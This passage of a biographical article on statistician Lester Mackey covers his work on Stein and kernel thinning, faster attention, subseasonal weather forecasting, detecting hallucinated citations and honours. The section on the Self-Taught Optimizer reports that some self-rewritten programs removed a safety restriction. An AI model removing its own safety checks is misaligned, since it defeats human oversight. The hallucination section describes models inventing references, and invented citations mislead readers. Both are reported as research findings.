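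They also used the score to tune a fast, biased sampler. Judged by effective sample size, the best setting was the most aggressive shortcut available, but it produced a sample much too spread out. The kernel score was best at an intermediate setting, whose sample looked most like the target. They proved, however, that the score can fail when the kernel vanishes at a distance and the gradient of log *p* is bounded, as it is for some heavy-tailed targets.

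### Choosing points by their score

A score for samples can also be used to improve them. With Marina Riabiz, Chris Oates and others, Mackey developed Stein thinning, which they published in 2022 as *Optimal Thinning of MCMC Output*. The method builds a small sample from the output of a random walk, at each step adding the point that gives the sample the lowest kernel Stein discrepancy. It tends to leave out the walk's early, unrepresentative points without a separate rule for discarding them.

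Bénard, Staber and Da Veiga (2023), in *Kernel Stein Discrepancy thinning*, showed that Stein thinning can select a very unrepresentative set of points. They took a target with two well-separated peaks, one holding 20% of the probability and the other 80%. They drew 3,000 points directly from it, so the input was already good, and used Stein thinning to select 300. On average, 53% of the selected points were in the smaller peak.

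Near one peak, the density is nearly that peak's weight times a bell curve, so its logarithm is nearly the logarithm of the weight plus that of the curve. Taking the derivative to get the score removes the weight, just as it removes the unknown constant *Z*, which is what makes the method usable. The score can therefore be used to check the shape of each cluster of points, but it has almost no information about how many points each cluster should contain.

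Bénard and colleagues also explained why the selected points can gather in regions of low probability, a second fault that Korba and colleagues had noticed in 2021. Each point's own term in the score includes the squared gradient of log *p*, so a small selection scores well if its points lie where the density is flat, including the low saddle between two peaks. In an example with two equal peaks, Stein thinning placed many points along this saddle.

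They proposed two corrections. One adds a penalty, −λ log *p*(*x*), which is larger for points in a low peak. (The unknown constant does not matter here because it adds the same amount for every point.) The other penalises points where log *p* curves upwards, as it does on a saddle. The corrected program put 11% of the points in the smaller peak, which is too few but much closer to 20%, and none along the saddle. They proved that, with rare exceptions, some value of λ gives the right proportions in the two-peak case, but it is hard to find without already knowing those proportions.

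### Kernel thinning

Thinning is most useful when using each point requires a lot of computation. In heart modelling, simulating a single set of parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time. The usual practice is to keep every hundredth or thousandth point of the walk, but cutting *n* points to √*n* this way raises the typical error from about *n*<sup>−1/2</sup> to *n*<sup>−1/4</sup>.

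Dwivedi and Mackey (2021), in *Kernel Thinning*, found a way to keep √*n* points with almost no loss. (Raaz Dwivedi was then at Berkeley.) Their program works as follows:

1. Take the points two at a time and send one of each pair to each half. The choice is random, but the program tilts the odds towards the assignment that reduces any imbalance so far, as measured by a kernel.
2. Split each half again in the same way until the subsets are small enough. Ten rounds turn 1,048,576 points into 1,024 subsets of 1,024 points each.
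3. Pick the subset that best matches the full sample. Then go through its points in turn, replacing each with whichever original point brings the match closest.

If points were assigned purely at random, the imbalance between the two halves would grow like the square root of the number of points, as the gap between heads and tails does in coin tossing. Tilting the odds keeps the imbalance nearly constant. In the last round, a nearly constant imbalance divided by √*n* points gives an error of about 1/√*n*, which is as good as the full sample's.

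The guarantee concerns the largest error over a whole class of functions that the kernel defines. For a target confined to a bounded region, it is very likely to be at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}$$

For a million points cut to a thousand, 1/√*n* is 0.001. Ignoring constants, the logarithm raises this to about 0.004, while a thousand random draws would give about 0.03. Other researchers had already proved that no method working only from *n* independent draws can beat 1/√*n* for every target, so there is little room for improvement.

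The guarantee is much weaker for targets that spread out without limit. If the tails are light, the bound includes a factor of (log *n*)<sup>(*d*+1)/2</sup>, which for a million points in ten dimensions is about 1.9 million, too large for the bound to be of practical use. But in Dwivedi and Mackey's experiments, kernel thinning did better than random sampling in dimensions from 2 to 100, so the method seems to work much better than the theory guarantees.

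A more immediate obstacle was the running time, which grows with the square of *n*, so a million points require on the order of a trillion comparisons. In 2022 Abhishek Shetty, Dwivedi and Mackey published *Distribution Compression in Near-linear Time*, which speeds up the thinning program by running it on small batches and merging the results. The time then grows only slightly faster than *n*.

Both methods assume that the original sample is accurate. *Debiased Distribution Compression* (Li, Dwivedi and Mackey, 2024) deals with samples from the wrong distribution, such as the output of a fast, biased walk. It first uses Stein thinning to correct the bias, then kernel thinning to compress the result. Stein thinning alone is only known to match the error rate of random draws, so it could need all *n* points to guarantee the accuracy that the combination achieves with √*n*. A faster version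 takes time proportional to *n*<sup>1.5</sup>, up to logarithmic factors. Even fewer points are enough if the task allows them to carry different weights. The correction still relies on a Stein discrepancy, so it presumably has the same difficulty with widely separated peaks.

### Faster attention in neural networks

The same idea of replacing many points with a few that give nearly the same averages also applies inside the neural networks behind chatbots and image generators. These networks process text or images as a sequence of tokens, such as word fragments or image patches. In a step called attention, each token has three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. The output for a token is a weighted average of the values of all *n* tokens:

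$$o_i=\frac{\sum_{l}e^{\beta q_i\cdot k_l}\,v_l}{\sum_{l}e^{\beta q_i\cdot k_l}}$$

Here *q*, *k* and *v* are the query, key and value, and β is a scaling constant. Every token needs a weight for every other token, so doubling the length of the input quadruples the work.

In *Low-Rank Thinning* (2025), Annabelle Carrell, Albert Gong, Shetty, Dwivedi and Mackey applied thinning to this problem in a method called Thinformer. In *WildCat* (2026), Tobias Schröder of Imperial College London and Mackey developed a faster alternative. WildCat randomly selects a small set of keys, one at a time, favoring keys that the earlier choices represent poorly. It then finds the best way to reconstruct every key's contribution from the selected ones. The result uses all the values, including those of unselected tokens.

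Schröder and Mackey compared the methods by using each in place of exact attention in two existing networks, one that generates images and one that classifies them. The table's quality loss is the drop in Inception Score, an automatic measure of the quality of generated images.

| Method | Image generation: speed-up | Quality loss | Image classification: accuracy | Speed-up of main layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
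| Exact attention | 1× | 0% | 82.55% | 1× |
| Performer | 3.46× | 35.14% | 80.91% | 7.29× |
| KDEformer | 0.72× | 2.02% | 82.04% | 3.28× |
| Thinformer | 2.32× | 1.79% | 82.16% | 8.84× |
| WildCat | 4.33× | 1.22% | 82.19% | 11.59× |

The difference in accuracy between WildCat and the earlier Thinformer is within the noise on both tasks, so WildCat's advantage is speed. For image generation, it kept 96 of 1,024 keys.

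Language models also store the keys and values of all the text they have processed so far, which takes a lot of memory for long documents. On 13 long-document tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, averaged 53.0 with everything stored. With three quarters of the store removed, it averaged 47.3 using Schröder and Mackey's method and 45.4 using the best of five other methods. At one sixteenth of the original size, the scores were 36.6 and 33.4. Results varied by task, and at the smallest size Schröder and Mackey's method scored 62 at finding a given passage, against 19 for the strongest alternative, but did worse on trivia questions.

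In theory, for bounded inputs, WildCat's error falls faster than any fixed power of *n* while its running time grows almost in proportion to *n*, but only when *n* is extremely large. Under the settings used to derive this result, the running time grows as *n* to the power 1 + 8/√(log log *n*). For a million tokens, that exponent is still about 5.9, far worse than the 2 of exact attention. The experiments, which instead use a small, fixed number of keys, are a better reason to take the method seriously.

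### Stein's method as a general tool

Liu and colleagues' monograph brings together a decade of results on Stein discrepancies from several fields. Qiang Liu, of the University of Texas at Austin, had worked with Jordan on the kernel formula of 2016. Chris Oates, of Newcastle University, had independently arrived at the Langevin Stein operator while looking for ways to reduce the random error in Monte Carlo averages, but had not connected it to Stein's method. He and Mackey then worked together on Stein Points (2018), which builds a representative set of points instead of selecting them from an existing sample.

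The monograph also covers uses beyond checking samples, including training generative models and estimating gradients. Other researchers have written software for these methods in R, Python, MATLAB and Julia. Gao and Arias-Castro combined several of these methods in one package, described in *Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Stein Sampling in R* (2026). The package offers both the Gaussian and the inverse multiquadric kernel. Gao and Arias-Castro repeat Gorham and Mackey's warning that a score near zero with the Gaussian kernel does not necessarily mean that a sample has converged.

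## Forecasting, language models and public roles, 2016 to 2026

Mackey knew little about weather forecasting until Judah Cohen, a climatologist at the consultancy Atmospheric and Environmental Research, asked for his help. Cohen based his long-range forecasts partly on patterns that recur from year to year, and he thought machine learning might improve on what he did in his head. According to Microsoft's *Is drought on the horizon?*, the two were still discussing a collaboration when Cohen heard about a government forecasting contest and suggested they enter. Mackey invited two Stanford graduate students, Jessica Hwang and Paulo Orenstein, who were also new to the subject.

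### The Subseasonal Climate Forecast Rodeo

The US Bureau of Reclamation, which provides irrigation water to a fifth of western farmers, ran the contest with the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. It wanted better subseasonal forecasts, which predict temperature or rainfall two to six weeks ahead. Weather agencies usually forecast by running a physical simulation of the atmosphere and oceans from current conditions. Small errors grow as the simulation runs, and after about two weeks it has lost most of its accuracy. Forecasts for whole seasons can use slow influences such as El Niño, but conditions in the weeks between depend on both those influences and the local weather.

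Every two weeks from April 2017 to April 2018, contestants predicted the average temperature and total precipitation at 514 points across the western United States. They did so for weeks 3–4 and for weeks 5–6. Hwang, Orenstein and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Subseasonal Forecasting in the Western U.S. with Machine Learning*, give the contest's score, which meteorologists call skill:

$$\text{skill}=\frac{\sum_g \hat a_g\,a_g}{\sqrt{\sum_g \hat a_g^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_g a_g^2}}$$

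Here *a* is the observed anomaly at point *g*, and *a* with a hat is the forecast anomaly. An anomaly is the difference between the weather and the 1981–2010 average for that time of year. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast with no relation to the weather scores about 0. If three places turn out 2 degrees warmer than usual, 1 degree warmer and 2 degrees colder, a forecast of +1, 0 and −1 scores 0.94, and so does a forecast of +10, 0 and −10. The score measures how well the forecast matches the pattern of warm and cold areas, but not the overall size of the anomalies.

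### Two models and their average

The team's first model starts with 20 to 23 possible predictors, including air pressure, sea surface temperature, sea ice, El Niño and the average of several physical simulations. For each target date, it trains only on data from within eight weeks of the same day in other years. It discards predictors one at a time, each time dropping the one whose removal hurts the score least, and stops when any further removal would lower the score by more than 0.01. It measures the effect of each removal by leaving out a year of data, fitting to the rest and predicting the missing year. The model typically kept seven predictors for temperature and four or five for precipitation.

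The second model uses only past temperatures to predict temperature, or past precipitation to predict precipitation. It finds earlier dates that resemble the target date by comparing the anomalies over a 60-day stretch about a year before each. For temperature, it fits a weighted sum of the temperatures on the 20 best-matching dates and a few recent measurements. For precipitation, the single best match worked as well as 20. The matches for temperatures after 2015 came mostly from after 2010, which is consistent with the record heat of those years.

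Towards the end of the contest, the team found that averaging the two models' forecasts worked better than using either alone. They first treated each forecast's 514 anomalies as a vector and scaled it to length 1. Hwang and colleagues proved that the score of the average equals the average of the scores divided by the length of the averaged vector. When two forecasts disagree, that length is less than 1, so the division raises a positive average score. For example, if two forecasts each score 0.3 and are at right angles to each other, their average has length 0.71 and scores 0.42. The division makes a negative average score worse, so averaging helps only if the models already have some skill.

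The table shows average skill over the contest year. The official forecast is the US government's physical model, corrected for its usual errors.

| Forecast | Temperature, weeks 3–4 | Temperature, weeks 5–6 | Precipitation, weeks 3–4 | Precipitation, weeks 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Top contestant | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Predictor selection | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
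| Similar past dates | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Average of the two | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The last three rows come from running the finished models over the contest year afterwards, while the top contestant's scores are for forecasts submitted live. In this retrospective comparison, the average beats the top contestant in all four tasks. During the contest, Mackey's team was still changing its methods. It came first for temperature in weeks 3–4 and second for precipitation in weeks 5–6. Mackey's curriculum vitae also lists a first place for "hindcasting" temperature (predicting past weather from the data available at the time) and gives the contest's total prize money as $525,000.

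Hwang and colleagues also tested the models on the years from 2011. The average of the two was more skillful overall than a reconstructed version of the official forecast, but for temperature in weeks 3–4 it was less skillful in 2011, 2013 and 2014. Adding the official forecast to the average gave better results than either the two-model average or the official forecast alone. Compared with the official forecast, the three-way average raised skill by 40% and 50% for the two temperature tasks, to 0.36 and 0.32, and by 129% and 169% for precipitation, where the official forecast had little skill. This suggests that the historical patterns and the physical simulations contain different information.

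### Correcting the physical models

The team's next method learns to correct the recurring errors of a physical simulation. *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting* (Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022), published in *Nature Communications* in June 2023, describes the method, which averages the output of three small models. The first learns the simulation's typical error for each place and time of year and adjusts for it. The second applies the same kind of adjustment to the long-term average. The third combines the simulation, the long-term average and the latest observed weather. The first two also choose how much past data to learn from, based on what would have worked best recently.

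They tested the method on the contiguous United States from 2018 to 2021, using the contest's skill score. The strongest simulation came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Correction improved its temperature skill by 60–90%, from a starting level of 0.18–0.25, and its precipitation skill by 40–69%, from 0.11–0.15. The weaker US government model had larger percentage gains, 109–289% for temperature and 165–253% for precipitation, but it started at 0.17 or less. These figures put ECMWF's corrected temperature skill below 0.5.

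Weather agencies already correct their simulations, so the comparison with raw output somewhat overstates the method's benefit. Compared with ECMWF's own corrected forecast, the method still raised precipitation skill by 70%, from 0.11. ECMWF's simulation was too dry by an average of 8.1 mm, and the method reduced this only to 6.2 mm. Mouatadid and colleagues suggest that the climate may have shifted in some regions, which would make past errors a poor guide to present ones. They present the method as an addition to better physical modelling rather than a replacement for it.

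### Subseasonal forecasts in 2025 and 2026

A single predicted temperature is not very useful a month ahead, when the uncertainty is large. Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, therefore correct probabilities directly. For each place and week, they divide past weather into five equally common ranges, from coldest to warmest or driest to wettest, and forecast the chance of each. The error of a forecast is

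$$\text{RPS}=\sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(F(k)-O(k)\big)^2$$

where *F*(*k*) is the forecast chance that the weather falls in the lowest *k* ranges, and *O*(*k*) is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The skill score is 1 minus the forecast's total error divided by the total error of someone who always gives each range a 20% chance.

For example, suppose a forecast gives the five ranges, from coldest to warmest, chances of 10%, 10%, 20%, 20% and 40%. If the week falls in the warmest range, the forecast's error is 0.57, compared with 1.20 for equal chances, so its skill is 0.53. If the week falls in the coldest range, the error is 1.97 and the skill is −0.64. A forecaster who leans the wrong way about as often as the right way will have an average skill near or below zero.

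In autumn 2025 ECMWF ran the first season of the AI Weather Quest, a contest of live global forecasts. Mackey's team entered MicroDuet, which corrects both ECMWF's simulation and a neural network's adjusted version of it, then averages the two. MicroDuet came first for temperature, precipitation and air pressure in both week 3 and week 4, ahead of 34 teams and the models of six national and international forecasting centres. Although two of Guan's co-authors work at ECMWF, the result is strong evidence of MicroDuet's skill because teams had to submit their forecasts before the weather happened. In winter MicroDuet again placed first for both weeks and was the only entry among 37 teams to beat the combined forecast of the six centres for every variable.

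The forecasts are still weak in absolute terms. For autumn precipitation, all six centres' corrected models did worse than equal chances, while MicroDuet scored 0.06 to 0.07, meaning its total error was 6 to 7% lower than that of a forecast based only on the local climate. ECMWF's AI model for this range, AIFS-SUBS, averaged 0.03 in 2025, and the correction doubled that score.

Small average gains can still matter if they come during extreme weather. In November 2025 MicroDuet predicted a severe cold spell in the eastern United States about four weeks ahead, which ECMWF's corrected forecast missed. That is only one case, but Guan and colleagues also tested the method on every flood in a disaster-alert database from 2016 to 2026. ECMWF's raw rainfall forecasts had a skill of 0.04–0.06 for these floods. MicroDuet improved that by 76–92%, while the standard correction reduced it to almost zero.

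Machine learning is now moving into routine forecasting at this range. In a news item of 4 December 2026, *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), ECMWF describes the model as its first of this kind and says it provides experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead. The contest is also continuing as a long-term benchmark, according to ECMWF's *AI Weather Quest* (2026).

### Catching invented references

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, sometimes cite works that do not exist. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023), Mackey, Ayush Agrawal, Mirac Suzgun and Adam Kalai tested whether further questions to the same model could expose these invented references, without looking anything up. They proposed such references as a convenient case for studying hallucination, like the fruit fly in biology, because it is much easier to check whether a title exists than whether a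 general statement has any basis in a model's training data.

They tried two kinds of question. For the direct kind, they asked the model ten times whether a given paper exists and counted how often it answered yes. For the indirect kind, they asked who wrote the paper in three separate sessions, then had the model estimate how far the author lists agreed. The idea comes from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask for descriptions instead of a yes or no. The model should name the same authors each time for a real, well-known paper, but the names are likely to vary for a title it made up, because it has no authors to recall.

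For the test, they picked 200 computer-science topics at random and asked six models for five existing references per topic, or 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as real if the Bing search engine found it as an exact phrase. Four computer scientists checked 100 of the labels by hand, and each agreed with Bing on at least 99. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, invented 46.8% of its titles and ChatGPT 59.6%. The other four models, GPT-3 and three versions of Meta's Llama 2, invented between 66% and 77%.

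Both kinds of question worked fairly well with GPT-4. Given one real and one invented title, the best direct question ranked the real one higher about 89% of the time, and the indirect question about 88%. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama model, asking about authors worked better than asking directly. Combining the two approaches gave the best results for every model, but even this was not effective with GPT-3 and the smaller Llama models.

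The indirect question fails when an invented title resembles a famous one. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named the same two authors all three times, because they wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. Direct questions tend to fail on invented titles that sound plausible, such as a survey of a topic that nobody has surveyed.

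Agrawal and colleagues concluded that hallucination may be partly a fault in how models generate text, since the same model often contains enough information to identify what it made up. The results support this for the stronger models, though nobody could be sure which titles were in the training data without access to it. The researchers called their methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive", and noted that searching a publication index is better for anyone who only wants to catch false references.

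The invention rates describe models that are now several generations old. More recent studies count the false references that get past authors and reviewers into print, so their figures are not comparable with the 46.8%. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined every paper from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one hallucinated reference, half of them at the most recent conference. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Hua and Barbre (2026) confirmed 3 such references at a computing-education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers contained at least one.

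*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes invented works from real works cited with the wrong details. A search for the title alone would miss the wrong details. The paper cites an analysis of 100 hallucinated references in 53 papers from the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that Mackey helps to run. Two thirds of those references were complete fabrications. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit of 111 million references, found that false ones disproportionately credit men and scholars who are already prominent. The finding about prominent scholars fits the case of GPT-4's invented textbook, whose title led the model to well-known authors.

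### Code that improves itself

Mackey and Kalai also worked on programs that call a language model many times and keep its best answer. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, gave such a program its own code to improve. With GPT-4, the rewritten program did better on new problems, and its score on one logic puzzle rose from 21% to 75%. With two weaker models, performance got worse. The language model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) never changed, so this was not full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves every part of itself. But the researchers warned that later systems might also retrain the model, and they reported that a small share of the generated programs removed a safety restriction. They argued that it was better to study such problems with GPT-4 in a simple setting than to meet them first in more powerful models.

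### Public statements on AI

In an undated interview with the publisher of Science News, given after he joined Microsoft, Mackey said people should understand AI technologies in order to "hold them accountable to our standards of fairness and safety". He gave the examples of self-driving cars, tools that screen job applicants, and risk scores that inform bail and sentencing. About the last two, he asked, "How do we ensure that those decisions are fair and reflect our societal values?" He called this an increasingly active area of research. In 2023, he published a paper with Kalai and others on the harms that remain after programmers try to make an algorithm fair.

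He spent more of the interview on what AI could do for the poor. He wanted the field to give more attention and money to poverty, hunger and homelessness, and named poverty as the problem that keeps him up at night. His example was GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people and works hard to find them. Researchers had begun to turn satellite images into maps of likely poverty, which field workers could use to decide where to look. He also asked which social problems would benefit from machine learning, and how to give talented people a reason to work on them.

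Mackey made the same case to fellow researchers in July 2020, in a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning. AIhub's *#ICML2020 invited talk* (2020) reports that he described his work on nuclear proliferation, climate forecasting and COVID-19, along with the ALS prize and the projects of Statistics for Social Good. In one of those projects, students expected people who depend on food banks and shelters to avoid criticising these services in online reviews, but found that they were more likely to leave harsh reviews. He ended by asking researchers to teach, publish, incentivise and prioritise more machine learning for good. His CV lists 14 occasions on which he gave the talk, most recently at Harvard in April 2024.

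In August 2025 he took part in a panel, "The Future of Trustworthy AI", at a Computing Research Association training event, but his CV gives only the title and date. Neither the interview nor AIhub's account of the keynote includes a statement by him on catastrophic risk, regulation, or alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The warnings in the *Self-Taught Optimizer* paper, which he wrote with three co-authors, are the closest to such a statement.

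### Honours and conference service

On 4 October 2023 the MacArthur Foundation named Mackey a MacArthur Fellow, with $800,000 to spend as he liked. The foundation cited his ALS predictions, both stages of the subseasonal forecasting work, kernel thinning, and his use of Stein's method to judge samples. The same year he received the Bernoulli Society's Ethel Newbold Prize for research in mathematical statistics.

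In 2025 Mackey won the Presidents' Award of the Committee of Presidents of Statistical Societies (COPSS), which normally goes to a statistician under 41. The citation in COPSS (2025) first praises his "deep and beautiful theory transforming high-dimensional statistics and machine learning". It names his work on Stein discrepancies, ranking, recommender systems, random matrices and cross-validation, which estimates a model's accuracy by testing it on data held back from training. It also mentions applications to weather, climate and healthcare, and his "tremendously caring mentorship". Mackey's CV lists the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' Medallion Award and Lecture for 2026.

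He was a diversity and inclusion chair at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021, and in 2023 he chaired its ethics review, which examines papers that may raise ethical problems. In 2024 he was general chair of the conference and joined the board of the foundation that runs it. He also served on the US Census Bureau's scientific advisory committee in 2021 and 2022, and has advised the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad since 2024.
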